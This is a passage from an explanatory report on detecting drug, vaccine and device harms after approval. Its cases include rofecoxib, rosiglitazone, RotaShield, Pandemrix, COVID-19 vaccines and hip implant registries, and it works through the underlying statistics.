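| Heart attack | 20 | 4 |

Rofecoxib led to 21 fewer severe stomach complications, as intended, but 25 more patients had a serious clotting event, which offset much of the benefit.

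The published paper described the difference in heart attacks as a reduction with naproxen, and it left out three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reports that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the missing three more than four months before publication. According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Trials need cut-off dates, but the authors had time to mention the extra cases. Including them would have raised the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5.00, and attributing the difference to naproxen did more to reassure readers than leaving them out.

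### Was naproxen protective?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both. The naproxen theory was reasonable because, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, naproxen inhibited platelet clumping by 93% in laboratory tests, compared with 92% for low-dose aspirin.

To explain the whole difference, though, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Peter Jüni and colleagues combined observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of only 14%. If that was naproxen's true effect and rofecoxib did nothing, the 24 heart attacks should have split about 13 to 11 between rofecoxib and naproxen, not 20 to 4. The chance of 20 or more on rofecoxib would be about 1 in 400. Naproxen may therefore explain a little of the difference, but not plausibly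 most of it.

Jüni and colleagues also ran a cumulative meta-analysis of rofecoxib, adding trials in date order and recalculating the result each time. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of heart attack was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

A breakdown of their 2001 data by comparison group, reproduced in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, makes that conclusion less secure:

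| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |
| Other painkillers of the same type | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |

These results are roughly what we would expect if naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib had no effect on it. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that the three figures differed by more than chance (*p* = 0.41), but there were so few heart attacks that their test could easily have missed a real difference. The placebo trials also could not rule out a tripling of the risk, so they did not show that rofecoxib was safe.

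This evidence justified a prominent warning and a large trial designed to measure heart attacks, though it wasn't conclusive. Caution would also have done patients little harm. Karha and Topol cite a trial in people who had already had a bleeding ulcer, where repeat bleeding was about as common with an older painkiller plus a stomach-protecting drug as with celecoxib (6.4% and 4.9%). Merck never ran the heart trial, and the FDA did not require it.

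### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. It assigned 1,287 people to the standard dose of 25 mg a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, report that 46 people on rofecoxib had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11), with about seven extra events for every 1,000 people treated for a year. There were 21 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 9 in the placebo group.

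The investigators stopped the trial on September 30, 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib the same day. *Failing the Public Health* (2004) reports that more than 80 million people had taken the drug. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which cannot protect the heart, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the result.

It seems unlikely that rofecoxib was safe for the first 18 months of use. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the groups had similar event rates during that period. If the danger began only afterwards, most short-term users escaped it. But they chose the 18-month dividing point after seeing the data, and each part of the trial contained few events. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), which had longer follow-up, found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the results were compatible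 with an early increase. In VIGOR, the groups' event rates began to diverge after about a month.

### Graham's study and the estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases

David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, led a study of 1.4 million Californians insured by Kaiser Permanente who had filled prescriptions for this type of painkiller between 1999 and 2001. His team found 8,143 people who had been hospitalised with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each with up to four others of the same age, sex and region, then checked which of these painkillers, if any, each person was taking on the day of the event.

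Compared with people on celecoxib, people on rofecoxib had 1.59 times the odds of such an event (1.10 to 2.32). At high doses, the odds ratio was 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11), although only ten patients and eight controls were taking those doses. Here too, the result depended on the comparison group. Compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers at least two months earlier, the odds ratio for rofecoxib was 1.34, and the interval (0.98 to 1.82) included 1, which means no effect. The study also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

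Graham's team also estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They based this on 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses, and on risks measured in other studies rather than in the Kaiser patients. They used a relative risk of 5 for high doses, from VIGOR, and 2 for standard doses, from APPROVe. The background rates, from other studies, were 7.9 to 12.4 cases per 1,000 people a year.

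The published range implies that each prescription covered about 25 days, which gives 7.3 million person-years of use. The calculation then works out as follows:

| Dose | Person-years | Relative risk | Extra cases at the lower background rate | Extra cases at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0 million | 2 | 47,500 | 74,600 |
| High | 1.3 million | 5 | 40,600 | 63,700 |
| Total | 7.3 million | | 88,100 | 138,300 |

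The range accounts for uncertainty in the background rate but not in the relative risks, although VIGOR's confidence interval ran from 1.68 to 20. Using VIGOR's figure treats naproxen as if it were a placebo. The calculation also assumes that the risk began with the first tablet and that ordinary users had the same background rate as the people in those studies.

If the calculation instead uses the Kaiser study's odds ratios against former users (1.23 for standard doses and 3.00 for high doses), the total falls to between 31,000 and 49,000. Those ratios are imprecise too. It is reasonable to conclude that there were tens of thousands of extra cases, but 140,000 is near the top of what the evidence supports. The number of deaths is even less certain. Graham's team thought many of the cases had been fatal, but ten people died in each group of APPROVe.

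### Merck's defence

According to HCPLive, Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee in November 2004 that the combined trials before APPROVe had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between rofecoxib and placebo. The placebo figure in Jüni's data supports his statement. Results from the observational studies also varied, with relative risks from 1.0 to 3.15 in Karha and Topol's table, partly because the studies measured different doses and outcomes.

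A later analysis contradicts him. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled patient-level data from 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants and found that the risk was visible nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal, HealthDay reported. Merck objected in a letter to The Irish Times that the researchers were paid consultants to lawyers suing the company and had used unreliable methods. Their consulting work is a good reason to check the analysis, but Merck had at least as much at stake in the result.

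Merck also had worrying data from two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, the company analysed them and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib, compared with 12 among 1,078 on placebo. It did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA. These were deaths from all causes, so they don't directly refute what the chief executive said about heart events. But once Merck knew of them, it should not have relied on naproxen to explain VIGOR.

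Rofecoxib is therefore only partly a case of disregarded harm. The imbalance was in the data by 2000 and people explained it away, but their explanation was defensible until someone compared the drug with a placebo for long enough.

### The rosiglitazone meta-analysis

No placebo-controlled trial settled whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who had co-written the 2001 paper on rofecoxib, and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled the results of 42 trials, many of them from an online register kept by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. Most of the trials had tested how well the drug controlled blood sugar. They had recorded few heart attacks, and no independent committee had checked most of those.

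| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 (0.43%) | 22 of 6,106 (0.36%) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) |
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) |
| Simple total | 86 of 14,376 (0.60%) | 72 of 11,635 (0.62%) |

Heart attacks were more common with rosiglitazone in every row except the total. The total is reversed because of ADOPT, which followed patients for about four years, so many had heart attacks, and had two comparison patients for every one on rosiglitazone. Adding up the columns therefore gives the comparison group a higher proportion of patients with long follow-up. A meta-analysis avoids this by comparing the groups within each trial before averaging the results. Nissen and Wolski's odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98).

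That result was fragile. Calculating back from the confidence interval gives about 13 more heart attacks among rosiglitazone users than expected if the drug had no effect. An excess below about 12 would not have been statistically significant, so the finding could have disappeared if doctors had misclassified a few chest pains.

Trials with no heart attacks caused another problem. An odds ratio can't be calculated when both groups have zero cases, so Nissen and Wolski's method ignored such trials. Other researchers kept them in by adding a small fraction of a case to each group, and they got lower odds ratios that were no longer statistically significant. Neither method is clearly wrong. The choice between them barely matters when events are common, but heart attacks were rare in these trials.

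Meta-analysis is still often the best way to look for a harm that no single trial could detect. Nissen and Wolski could use existing results, whereas a new trial would have needed 30,000 people per group. Meta-analysis also keeps the benefit of randomisation, and the FDA used it to link antidepressants to suicidal thoughts in young people. But pooling can't recover heart attacks that nobody recorded or add a placebo group to a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, and it may mislead if companies publish only their favourable trials.

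### RECORD and its re-examination

GlaxoSmithKline already had a heart trial, RECORD, under way. It enrolled 4,447 people whose diabetes was poorly controlled on one of two older drugs. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took both older drugs together. After an average of five and a half years, 321 people on rosiglitazone and 323 in the other group had gone into hospital or died because of heart or blood vessel disease.

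These totals include many kinds of illness, so they are less reassuring than they look. There were 64 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 56 in the comparison group, a relative risk of 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43, so RECORD could not distinguish between them. It did confirm that rosiglitazone increases the risk of heart failure, which roughly doubled, with 61 cases compared with 29.

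RECORD was also open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. A committee that did not know this judged the suspected heart attacks, but it saw only the cases that doctors sent to it. In 2010, the FDA reviewer Thomas Marciniak reviewed patient files and found cases that the investigators had mishandled, more often in ways that favoured rosiglitazone.

The FDA then required an independent review, in which the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD and got nearly the same results as the original investigators. Biased judging of the known cases is therefore an unlikely explanation for the trial's findings. But the review could not recover information that doctors had never written down or make the trial larger.

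### Different decisions in Europe and the United States

On September 23, 2010, European regulators recommended suspending rosiglitazone, and it never returned to sale in the European Union. The FDA announced the same day that it would keep the drug available under restricted distribution, mainly for patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines, including pioglitazone. In 2013, after the Duke review, the FDA decided to lift most of the restrictions, and in 2015 it ended the remaining special programme.

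The two regulators had much the same evidence but disagreed about what to do while it remained uncertain. The European decision was easier to defend at the time, because most patients would lose little by switching to pioglitazone, which lowered blood sugar about as well without a similar heart attack signal. Pioglitazone had other problems, including heart failure and the possible link to bladder cancer. The FDA's later decision was also reasonable as a judgement about heart attacks, but by then few doctors were prescribing rosiglitazone.

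Later studies have not settled the argument. In 2010, Graham and colleagues compared about 227,000 older Americans who had started either rosiglitazone or pioglitazone. Those on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths, but their heart attack rate was only 1.06 times as high (0.96 to 1.18). In 2020, researchers used individual patient data from 33 trials to estimate an odds ratio of 1.17 for heart attacks (0.92 to 1.51). For heart attacks, heart failure and deaths combined, it was 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61).

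The case against rofecoxib is much stronger than the case against rosiglitazone. In APPROVe, rofecoxib more than doubled the number of heart attacks compared with a placebo, and the Kaiser study suggested a higher risk at higher doses. The mechanism was also plausible, and a related drug, celecoxib, appeared to cause the same harm. In a polyp trial described by NEJM Clinician, 16 of 685 people on celecoxib had a serious heart event or stroke, compared with 7 of 679 on placebo. If rosiglitazone causes heart attacks at all, it probably raises the risk by less than half, and a handful of misclassified cases or a different statistical method can make an effect of that size appear or disappear. Its link to heart failure isn't in serious dispute.

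### Heart trials for every new diabetes drug

In December 2008, the FDA responded to the rosiglitazone dispute by asking makers of new diabetes drugs to measure heart risk directly. Before approval, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to lie below 1.8. If the interval reached 1.3 or higher, the company had to run or finish a larger trial after approval.

For a trial with two equal groups and a drug that has no effect on the heart, the number of heart events needed for a 90% chance of meeting a limit *L* is about:

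4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *L*)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events and a limit of 1.3 about 610. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 610 events take about 30,500 patient-years. Companies therefore enrolled thousands of people who had heart disease or were at high risk of it. This made the trials faster and included patients whom earlier diabetes trials had often left out.

The large trials of approved drugs did not find the rise in heart attacks the FDA feared. A trial of saxagliptin in 16,492 people found no difference from placebo in the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. But 3.5% of those on the drug went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. A standard approval programme would probably have missed this increase.

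Other trials found benefits. Among 7,020 people with diabetes and heart disease, 3.7% of those on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. In a trial of liraglutide with 9,340 people, 13.0% of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 14.9% on placebo. Doctors now prescribe both kinds of drug partly to protect the heart. The FDA had asked only for proof that the drugs were not too harmful, but a trial large enough to rule out a modest harm can also detect a benefit of similar size.

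In March 2020, the FDA proposed dropping the two limits because the trials had not shown the danger that prompted the limits. Its draft guidance asked instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug before approval, including exposure in older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. With a comparison group of the same size and the same 2% yearly rate, researchers would expect about 160 heart events. By the formula above, that is enough to rule out a rise of about two-thirds, but not the 43% rise that Nissen and Wolski reported for rosiglitazone.

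## Monitoring of health records: vaccines from RotaShield to COVID-19

The heart trials of diabetes drugs took years and needed thousands of volunteers. Hospitals and health insurers routinely record the illnesses of millions of people, and researchers can search those records for a harm without recruiting anyone. This method suits vaccines well because a vaccination has an exact date, many healthy people get one within a few months, and most reactions appear within weeks.

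### Observed and expected cases

Researchers first use the background rate to work out how many cases of an illness to expect if the vaccine does not cause it. If they expect two cases in the six weeks after vaccination and find eight, they then need to decide whether the difference is due to chance.

For *c* observed cases and *m* expected cases, a common test statistic is:

*m* − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/*m*)

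The formula applies when *c* exceeds *m*, and otherwise the statistic is zero. Eight observed and two expected cases give 2 − 8 + 8 × ln 4, or about 5.1. This is the natural logarithm of about 160, and eight cases are about 160 times as probable if the vaccine quadruples the rate as if it does nothing.

The more often researchers check the data, the higher the statistic must be to count as a signal, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Comparing many side effects creates the same problem, though it is smaller for weekly checks on one vaccine, because each check includes all the earlier data. It is still serious. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period of surveillance. For a single check on a large number of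 cases, about 1.4 would be enough. Researchers who monitor continuously until they expect 10 cases need 3.5, and those who continue until they expect 1,000 need 4.3. A statistic of 5.1 exceeds all of these thresholds.

Under these rules, a single case can set off an alarm if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva therefore suggest waiting for at least three to six cases before raising an alarm. The table uses their results for a minimum of three cases and surveillance that stops at 50 expected cases. The last column assumes that the illness normally affects 1 in 100,000 people during the weeks that researchers watch.

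| True relative risk | Chance of detecting it | Expected cases at the average alarm | People vaccinated by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83% | 19.8 | about 2 million |
| 2 | almost 100% | 8.5 | 850,000 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 1.5 | 150,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.3 | 33,000 |

Even an ideal system therefore lets many people take a harmful vaccine before it raises an alarm, though it catches the largest risks soonest.

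*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the test also treats the background rate as exactly known. If the true expected number in the first example were four instead of two, the statistic would fall from 5.1 to 1.5, and there would be no alarm.

### Weekly checks in the United States

The Vaccine Safety Datalink links vaccination records to later diagnoses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started it with four health plans in 1990, and it later grew to cover more than nine million people at a time, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013). It added weekly monitoring in 2005, after problems with rofecoxib and the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield had shown the need for faster warnings.

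When the researchers tested their method on old data, it at first showed that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, although the older vaccine was known to cause more. The health plans had become better at recording seizures over time, which made the newer vaccine look worse. The researchers got the right answer only after they adjusted for this trend.

They also had trouble with an earlier version of the test, which required them to choose in advance the relative risk to look for. Suppose they expect 100 cases and see 120. A test for a doubling of the risk would favour "no effect", because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. A test for a 20% rise would slightly favour an increased risk. Kulldorff's formula avoids this choice by estimating the relative risk from the data.

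In one success that Davis describes, the Datalink found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). CDC then recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose. In another case, doctors reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in teenagers who had received a new meningitis vaccine. The weekly checks showed no increase, and vaccination continued. This was reassuring, but too few teenagers had been vaccinated by then to establish whether the vaccine raised the risk.

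### RotaShield's first fifteen reports

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against it, on August 31, 1998. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* reports that in earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds inside another. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group by chance about 39% of the time.

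Three of the five vaccinated infants who developed intussusception had fallen ill within a week of a dose. This timing was a stronger reason to suspect the vaccine than the imbalance in total cases. Because of the imbalance, the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines asked for monitoring.

By July 7, 1999, the national database of spontaneous reports on vaccines held 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. In the eight years before RotaShield, it had received four reports of the condition after all other vaccines combined, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004).

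The comparison with the background rate was less alarming. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June. Based on the rate of hospital admissions for intussusception in New York, CDC expected 14 to 16 infants to develop the condition in the week after a dose even if the vaccine was harmless. It had reports of only 11 such cases. Spontaneous reports miss many cases, but even doubling the 11 gives a test statistic of only about 1.4.

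The timing was a stronger reason to suspect the vaccine. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill three to seven days after a dose, and none in the first two days. If doctors had been blaming the vaccine only because it was recent, they should also have reported cases from the first two days.

CDC turned to health records for a comparison. In Minnesota, three vaccinated infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, when about half a case would be expected at the New York rate. For those numbers, the sequential test statistic is about 2.8, close to the threshold for a short period of surveillance. Records from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California suggested a risk 5.7 times as high in the first week, but only one vaccinated infant had fallen ill in that time, so the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50.

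On July 16, CDC advised doctors to postpone RotaShield vaccinations until November. It acknowledged that none of its three sources was conclusive, but their findings were consistent. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so American children would lose little by waiting, and the decision was right even on such limited evidence. The manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distribution at about the same time, and CDC's advisers permanently withdrew their recommendation on October 22.

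By the end of the year, the database held 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August. Most had arrived after the suspension made the news, which suggests that the first 15 reports had left out many cases.

### How large the risk was

Two larger studies confirmed the link. According to Iskander and colleagues, a case-control study found that intussusception was 37 times as likely in infants three to seven days after their first dose as in unvaccinated infants (12.6 to 110.1). A study of 463,277 children in health plans found it was 30 times as likely (8.8 to 104.9). Together, the studies implied one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* gives a slightly lower estimate, 1 in 12,000.

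Although the relative risk was very high, the absolute risk was small because few infants develop intussusception in any five-day period. At the New York rate, about 0.7 in 100,000 infants would. Thirty times that is 21 in 100,000, or about 1 in 4,800. The true figure was probably lower, since many infants received their first dose at two or three months, before the age when the condition is most common.

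From three weeks after vaccination, vaccinated infants had the same risk as unvaccinated infants. Their risk should have been lower if the vaccine had merely brought forward cases that would have happened anyway, a possibility some researchers had considered.

### Did the withdrawal cost lives?

Rotavirus killed about 20 to 40 American children a year, but an estimated 600,000 children worldwide. VaxReport's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* reported that the bioethicist Charles Weijer argued it was "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where 1 in 200 children died of rotavirus.

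The arithmetic supports him. Among 100,000 children in such a country, rotavirus would kill 500. A vaccine that prevented even half of those deaths would save 250 children. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, it would cause 20 cases of intussusception, so even if every case were fatal, it would save far more children than it killed.

Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, accept that the American withdrawal was prudent but say that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths. That figure is probably too high. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* estimates that today's vaccines, given with other routine injections, would prevent about 38% of rotavirus deaths in poorer countries. If RotaShield had worked equally well and every child had received it from the start, it would have prevented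 about 190,000 of 500,000 deaths a year, or 1.9 million over a decade. But by July 2011, five years after the first of the newer vaccines reached the American market, no low-income country had added one to its national programme.

There was also little evidence that RotaShield worked in those countries. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that public health experts wanted to test it there, but some governments were reluctant to try a product that had left the American market. Even a tenth of Bhan and Green's lowest figure would be 200,000 children, so the lack of trials was a serious mistake. CDC's decision was right for American children, but other countries needed to weigh the vaccine's risks and benefits for themselves.

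### Comparing infants with themselves

RotaShield's two main successors, Rotarix and RotaTeq, were each tested in a trial of at least 60,000 infants, and neither trial found a link with intussusception. Researchers in several countries later detected a risk much smaller than RotaShield's, partly by comparing the period soon after vaccination with other periods in the same infants' lives.

In a self-controlled case series, researchers study only people who had the illness and compare how often it began soon after vaccination with how often it began at other times. Suppose 100 infants developed intussusception within 100 days of a dose. If the vaccine had no effect, about seven cases should fall in the first week. If 30 do, that week averages 4.3 cases a day, compared with 0.75 a day over the other 93 days, so the risk in the first week is about 5.7 times as high as in the rest of the period.

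This design removes confounding by anything that stays the same throughout, such as an infant's sex, genes or family income. Researchers must adjust separately for age, because intussusception is naturally most common between 4 and 10 months. The result can also mislead if illness affects the timing of vaccination, for example because doctors postpone a sick child's next dose. The design is poorly suited to harms that develop slowly, because they have no clear period of higher risk to compare with the rest of the time.

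In a Mexican study of 750 infants, Rotarix was linked to 6.49 times the baseline risk of intussusception in the first week after the first dose (confidence interval 4.17 to 10.09). Over the first 31 days, the risk was 1.75 times baseline, because the later weeks diluted the effect. The vaccine caused an estimated 3.7 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, roughly a third of RotaShield's 10 per 100,000.

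Yen and colleagues set the harms against the benefits for one year's births, followed to age five:

| Country | Rotavirus admissions prevented | Intussusception admissions caused | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Intussusception deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 11,551 | 41 | 663 | 2 |
| Brazil | 69,572 | 55 | 640 | 3 |
| United States | 53,444 | 35 to 166 | 14 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

These are estimates, but the benefits would outweigh the harms even if the harms were ten times as numerous, and the countries kept vaccinating.

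### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

In 2009 and 2010, many European countries used Pandemrix, a vaccine against pandemic flu. Doctors in Sweden and Finland then noticed an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lasting illness that causes overwhelming sleepiness. Authorities in both countries announced investigations in August 2010. Studies of health records there and elsewhere confirmed a link to the vaccine, and in July 2011 European regulators advised against giving Pandemrix to most people under 20.

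Estimates of the risk differed between countries, partly because narcolepsy often takes years to diagnose. Vaccinated children probably saw specialists sooner because of news about the vaccine. Suppose ten children develop narcolepsy in each of two equally large groups, one vaccinated and one unvaccinated. If doctors diagnose eight of the vaccinated children but only four of the others before a study ends, the vaccine will appear to double the risk. Publicity cannot explain the whole increase, because Finnish researchers also found an increase among cases from before the news broke.

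Countries had also vaccinated different age groups, and pandemic flu was spreading at different times during their campaigns. Flu infection may also contribute to narcolepsy, which makes it harder to tell how much of the increase the vaccine caused. Self-controlled studies have a similar problem because families often can't say which month the sleepiness began.

### Clots and heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

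The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines used a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported recently vaccinated patients who had both blood clots in unusual places and very few platelets. Platelets help blood to clot, so the combination was strange enough for a handful of cases to cause concern, as with thalidomide.

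European regulators concluded on April 7 that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine, about three months after Britain began using it. Denmark dropped the vaccine a week later. Britain kept it but offered younger adults an alternative. Both decisions were reasonable. Denmark had few infections and other vaccines available, while younger adults seemed to face a higher risk of clots and were at less risk from COVID-19. Stopping would have done far more harm in a country with a severe outbreak and no alternative.

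American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13 after six reported cases and allowed it again ten days later with a warning. In May 2022, the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

The Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The risk is highest in young men and teenage boys, particularly after the second dose. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025), individual case reports in Israel and the United States revealed the problem. The Datalink and a similar FDA system then quickly measured the increase, and studies in several other countries confirmed it. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, about six months after the first vaccinations. That autumn, Sweden and Finland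 stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men, while the United States kept both vaccines in use.

Researchers can miss a harm of this kind if they look only at the total. Suppose they expect 20 cases of myocarditis among all vaccinated people, one of them in a young man. If the vaccine multiplies young men's risk by ten and affects nobody else, there will be 29 cases in all. The test statistic for everyone is 1.8, too low for an alarm. For young men alone, with ten cases against one expected, it is 14, which is high enough. A few case reports can prompt researchers to examine young men separately.

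The balance of harm and benefit has also changed since 2021. The vaccines prevented many deaths when few people had immunity, and COVID-19 can also inflame the heart. A healthy young man who has already been infected gains much less from another dose, so even a small risk of myocarditis matters more for him. In June 2025, the FDA extended the myocarditis warnings for the mRNA vaccines. In August, it limited approval of that season's COVID-19 vaccines to people aged 65 or older and younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk.

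Regulators are still finding new risks in other vaccines. In 2026, the FDA required the label of the flu vaccine Flucelvax to warn of seizures in children aged six months to four years, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

### Sentinel and the search for unknown harms

Sentinel is the FDA's network for using health records to check the safety of drugs. The agency launched it in 2016 after a pilot that began in 2009. Insurers and other partners keep their own patients' records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, each partner runs the same program on its own data, so the records can stay under its control (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025, *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management*).

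The network works well when the FDA already suspects a harm. Norén and colleagues describe reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women taking newer blood thinners. The FDA checked health records and found that severe bleeding was more common among users, and that the risk differed between drugs. The agency then added the risk to the labels.

Searching for harms that nobody suspects is much harder. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, note that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 possible reactions make 225 million pairs. If none of the drugs caused any of the reactions, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 11 million pairs. A stricter test would flag fewer pairs but miss more real harms.

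In one pilot study, researchers reviewed around 500 statistical signals from British family doctors' records. They dismissed more than 400 early on and found no new side effects among the rest they examined. Three recent Sentinel searches, covering the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide and two other medicines, also produced no new signals. There may have been nothing new to find, so these results don't prove that the method failed. But in a review of more than 2,400 safety signals, only 2.9% were based on studies of this kind, and most of those studies were done to check a suspicion that came from another source.

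A spontaneous report starts with a doctor or patient who already suspects a particular drug. Health records contain only codes for diagnoses and prescriptions, which insurers mostly use to pay bills, and don't show whether anyone suspected a drug. They may leave out smoking, weight and medicines given in hospital, and an illness without its own code is hard to find. In a survey of drug companies cited by Norén and colleagues, half said they needed results within two weeks, but getting permission to use the records can take much longer.

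Gavin and colleagues argue that linking each patient's records from different sources would reveal rare harms sooner. They work for companies that provide data and research services, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. But linking would fill some gaps, because it could show both a prescription from one clinic and a later admission to a different hospital. It would not reduce the 225 million pairs of drugs and illnesses, so researchers would still need a reason to examine a particular pair.

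## Implant registries: metal-on-metal hips and vaginal mesh

Health records usually show that a patient had a hip replacement, but seldom which brand of implant. An implant registry records the brand of every implant and tracks which patients need another operation. Australia's registry identified a faulty metal hip within four years of its launch there. Britain had no comparable registry for vaginal mesh, and nobody knows how many women the mesh has injured.

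### How registries compare implants

Australia's joint replacement registry has covered the whole country since 2002. According to *Revision Risk Following Total Hip Arthroplasty in Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis*, surgeons complete a form at each operation, and staff ask hospitals for missing forms. Every month, staff link each implant to any later surgery on the same joint. They also check national death records once a year to identify patients who can no longer need another operation.

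A revision is a repeat operation in which a surgeon replaces, removes or adds at least one part of an artificial joint. The five-year revision rate is the share of implants that need a revision within five years. Researchers can't simply divide revisions by patients, because recent patients have had less time to need one. Suppose 1,000 people have implant A and 1,000 have implant B, which is newer:

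| | Implant A | Implant B |
|---|---|---|
| Time since surgery | 5 years for all 1,000 | 5 years for 500, 2 years for 500 |
| Revisions so far | 40 | 64 |
| Revisions divided by patients | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Five-year revision rate | 4.0% | 9.8% |

In the first two years, 30 of the 1,000 people with implant B (3%) needed a revision. Half of those 30 were in the older group, so 485 people in that group still had their original implant after two years. Over the next three years, 34 of those 485 (7%) needed a revision. Implant B therefore has a 97% chance of lasting two years and then a 93% chance of lasting three more. Multiplying the two gives a 90.2% chance of lasting five years, or a five-year revision rate of 9.8%.

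The Australian registry looks for implants with more than twice the revision rate typical of their class, where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Staff then adjust for differences between patients, and an independent panel of surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report, according to *Data Resource Profile*. The twofold threshold can miss smaller problems. If the typical revision rate were 4%, the registry wouldn't flag a new hip with a rate of 6%, even though that hip would lead to 200 extra operations for every 10,000 patients.

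Individual surgeons would struggle to notice even implant B's higher revision rate. A surgeon who used the implant in 50 patients would see, on average, about five revisions in five years instead of two, and could easily attribute the difference to chance.

### Clearance without a clinical trial

In the United States, companies can bring many medium-risk devices to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. According to *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Companies don't have to submit clinical data, as *Polydioxanone implants* notes,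 so many devices never go through the trials required for new drugs.

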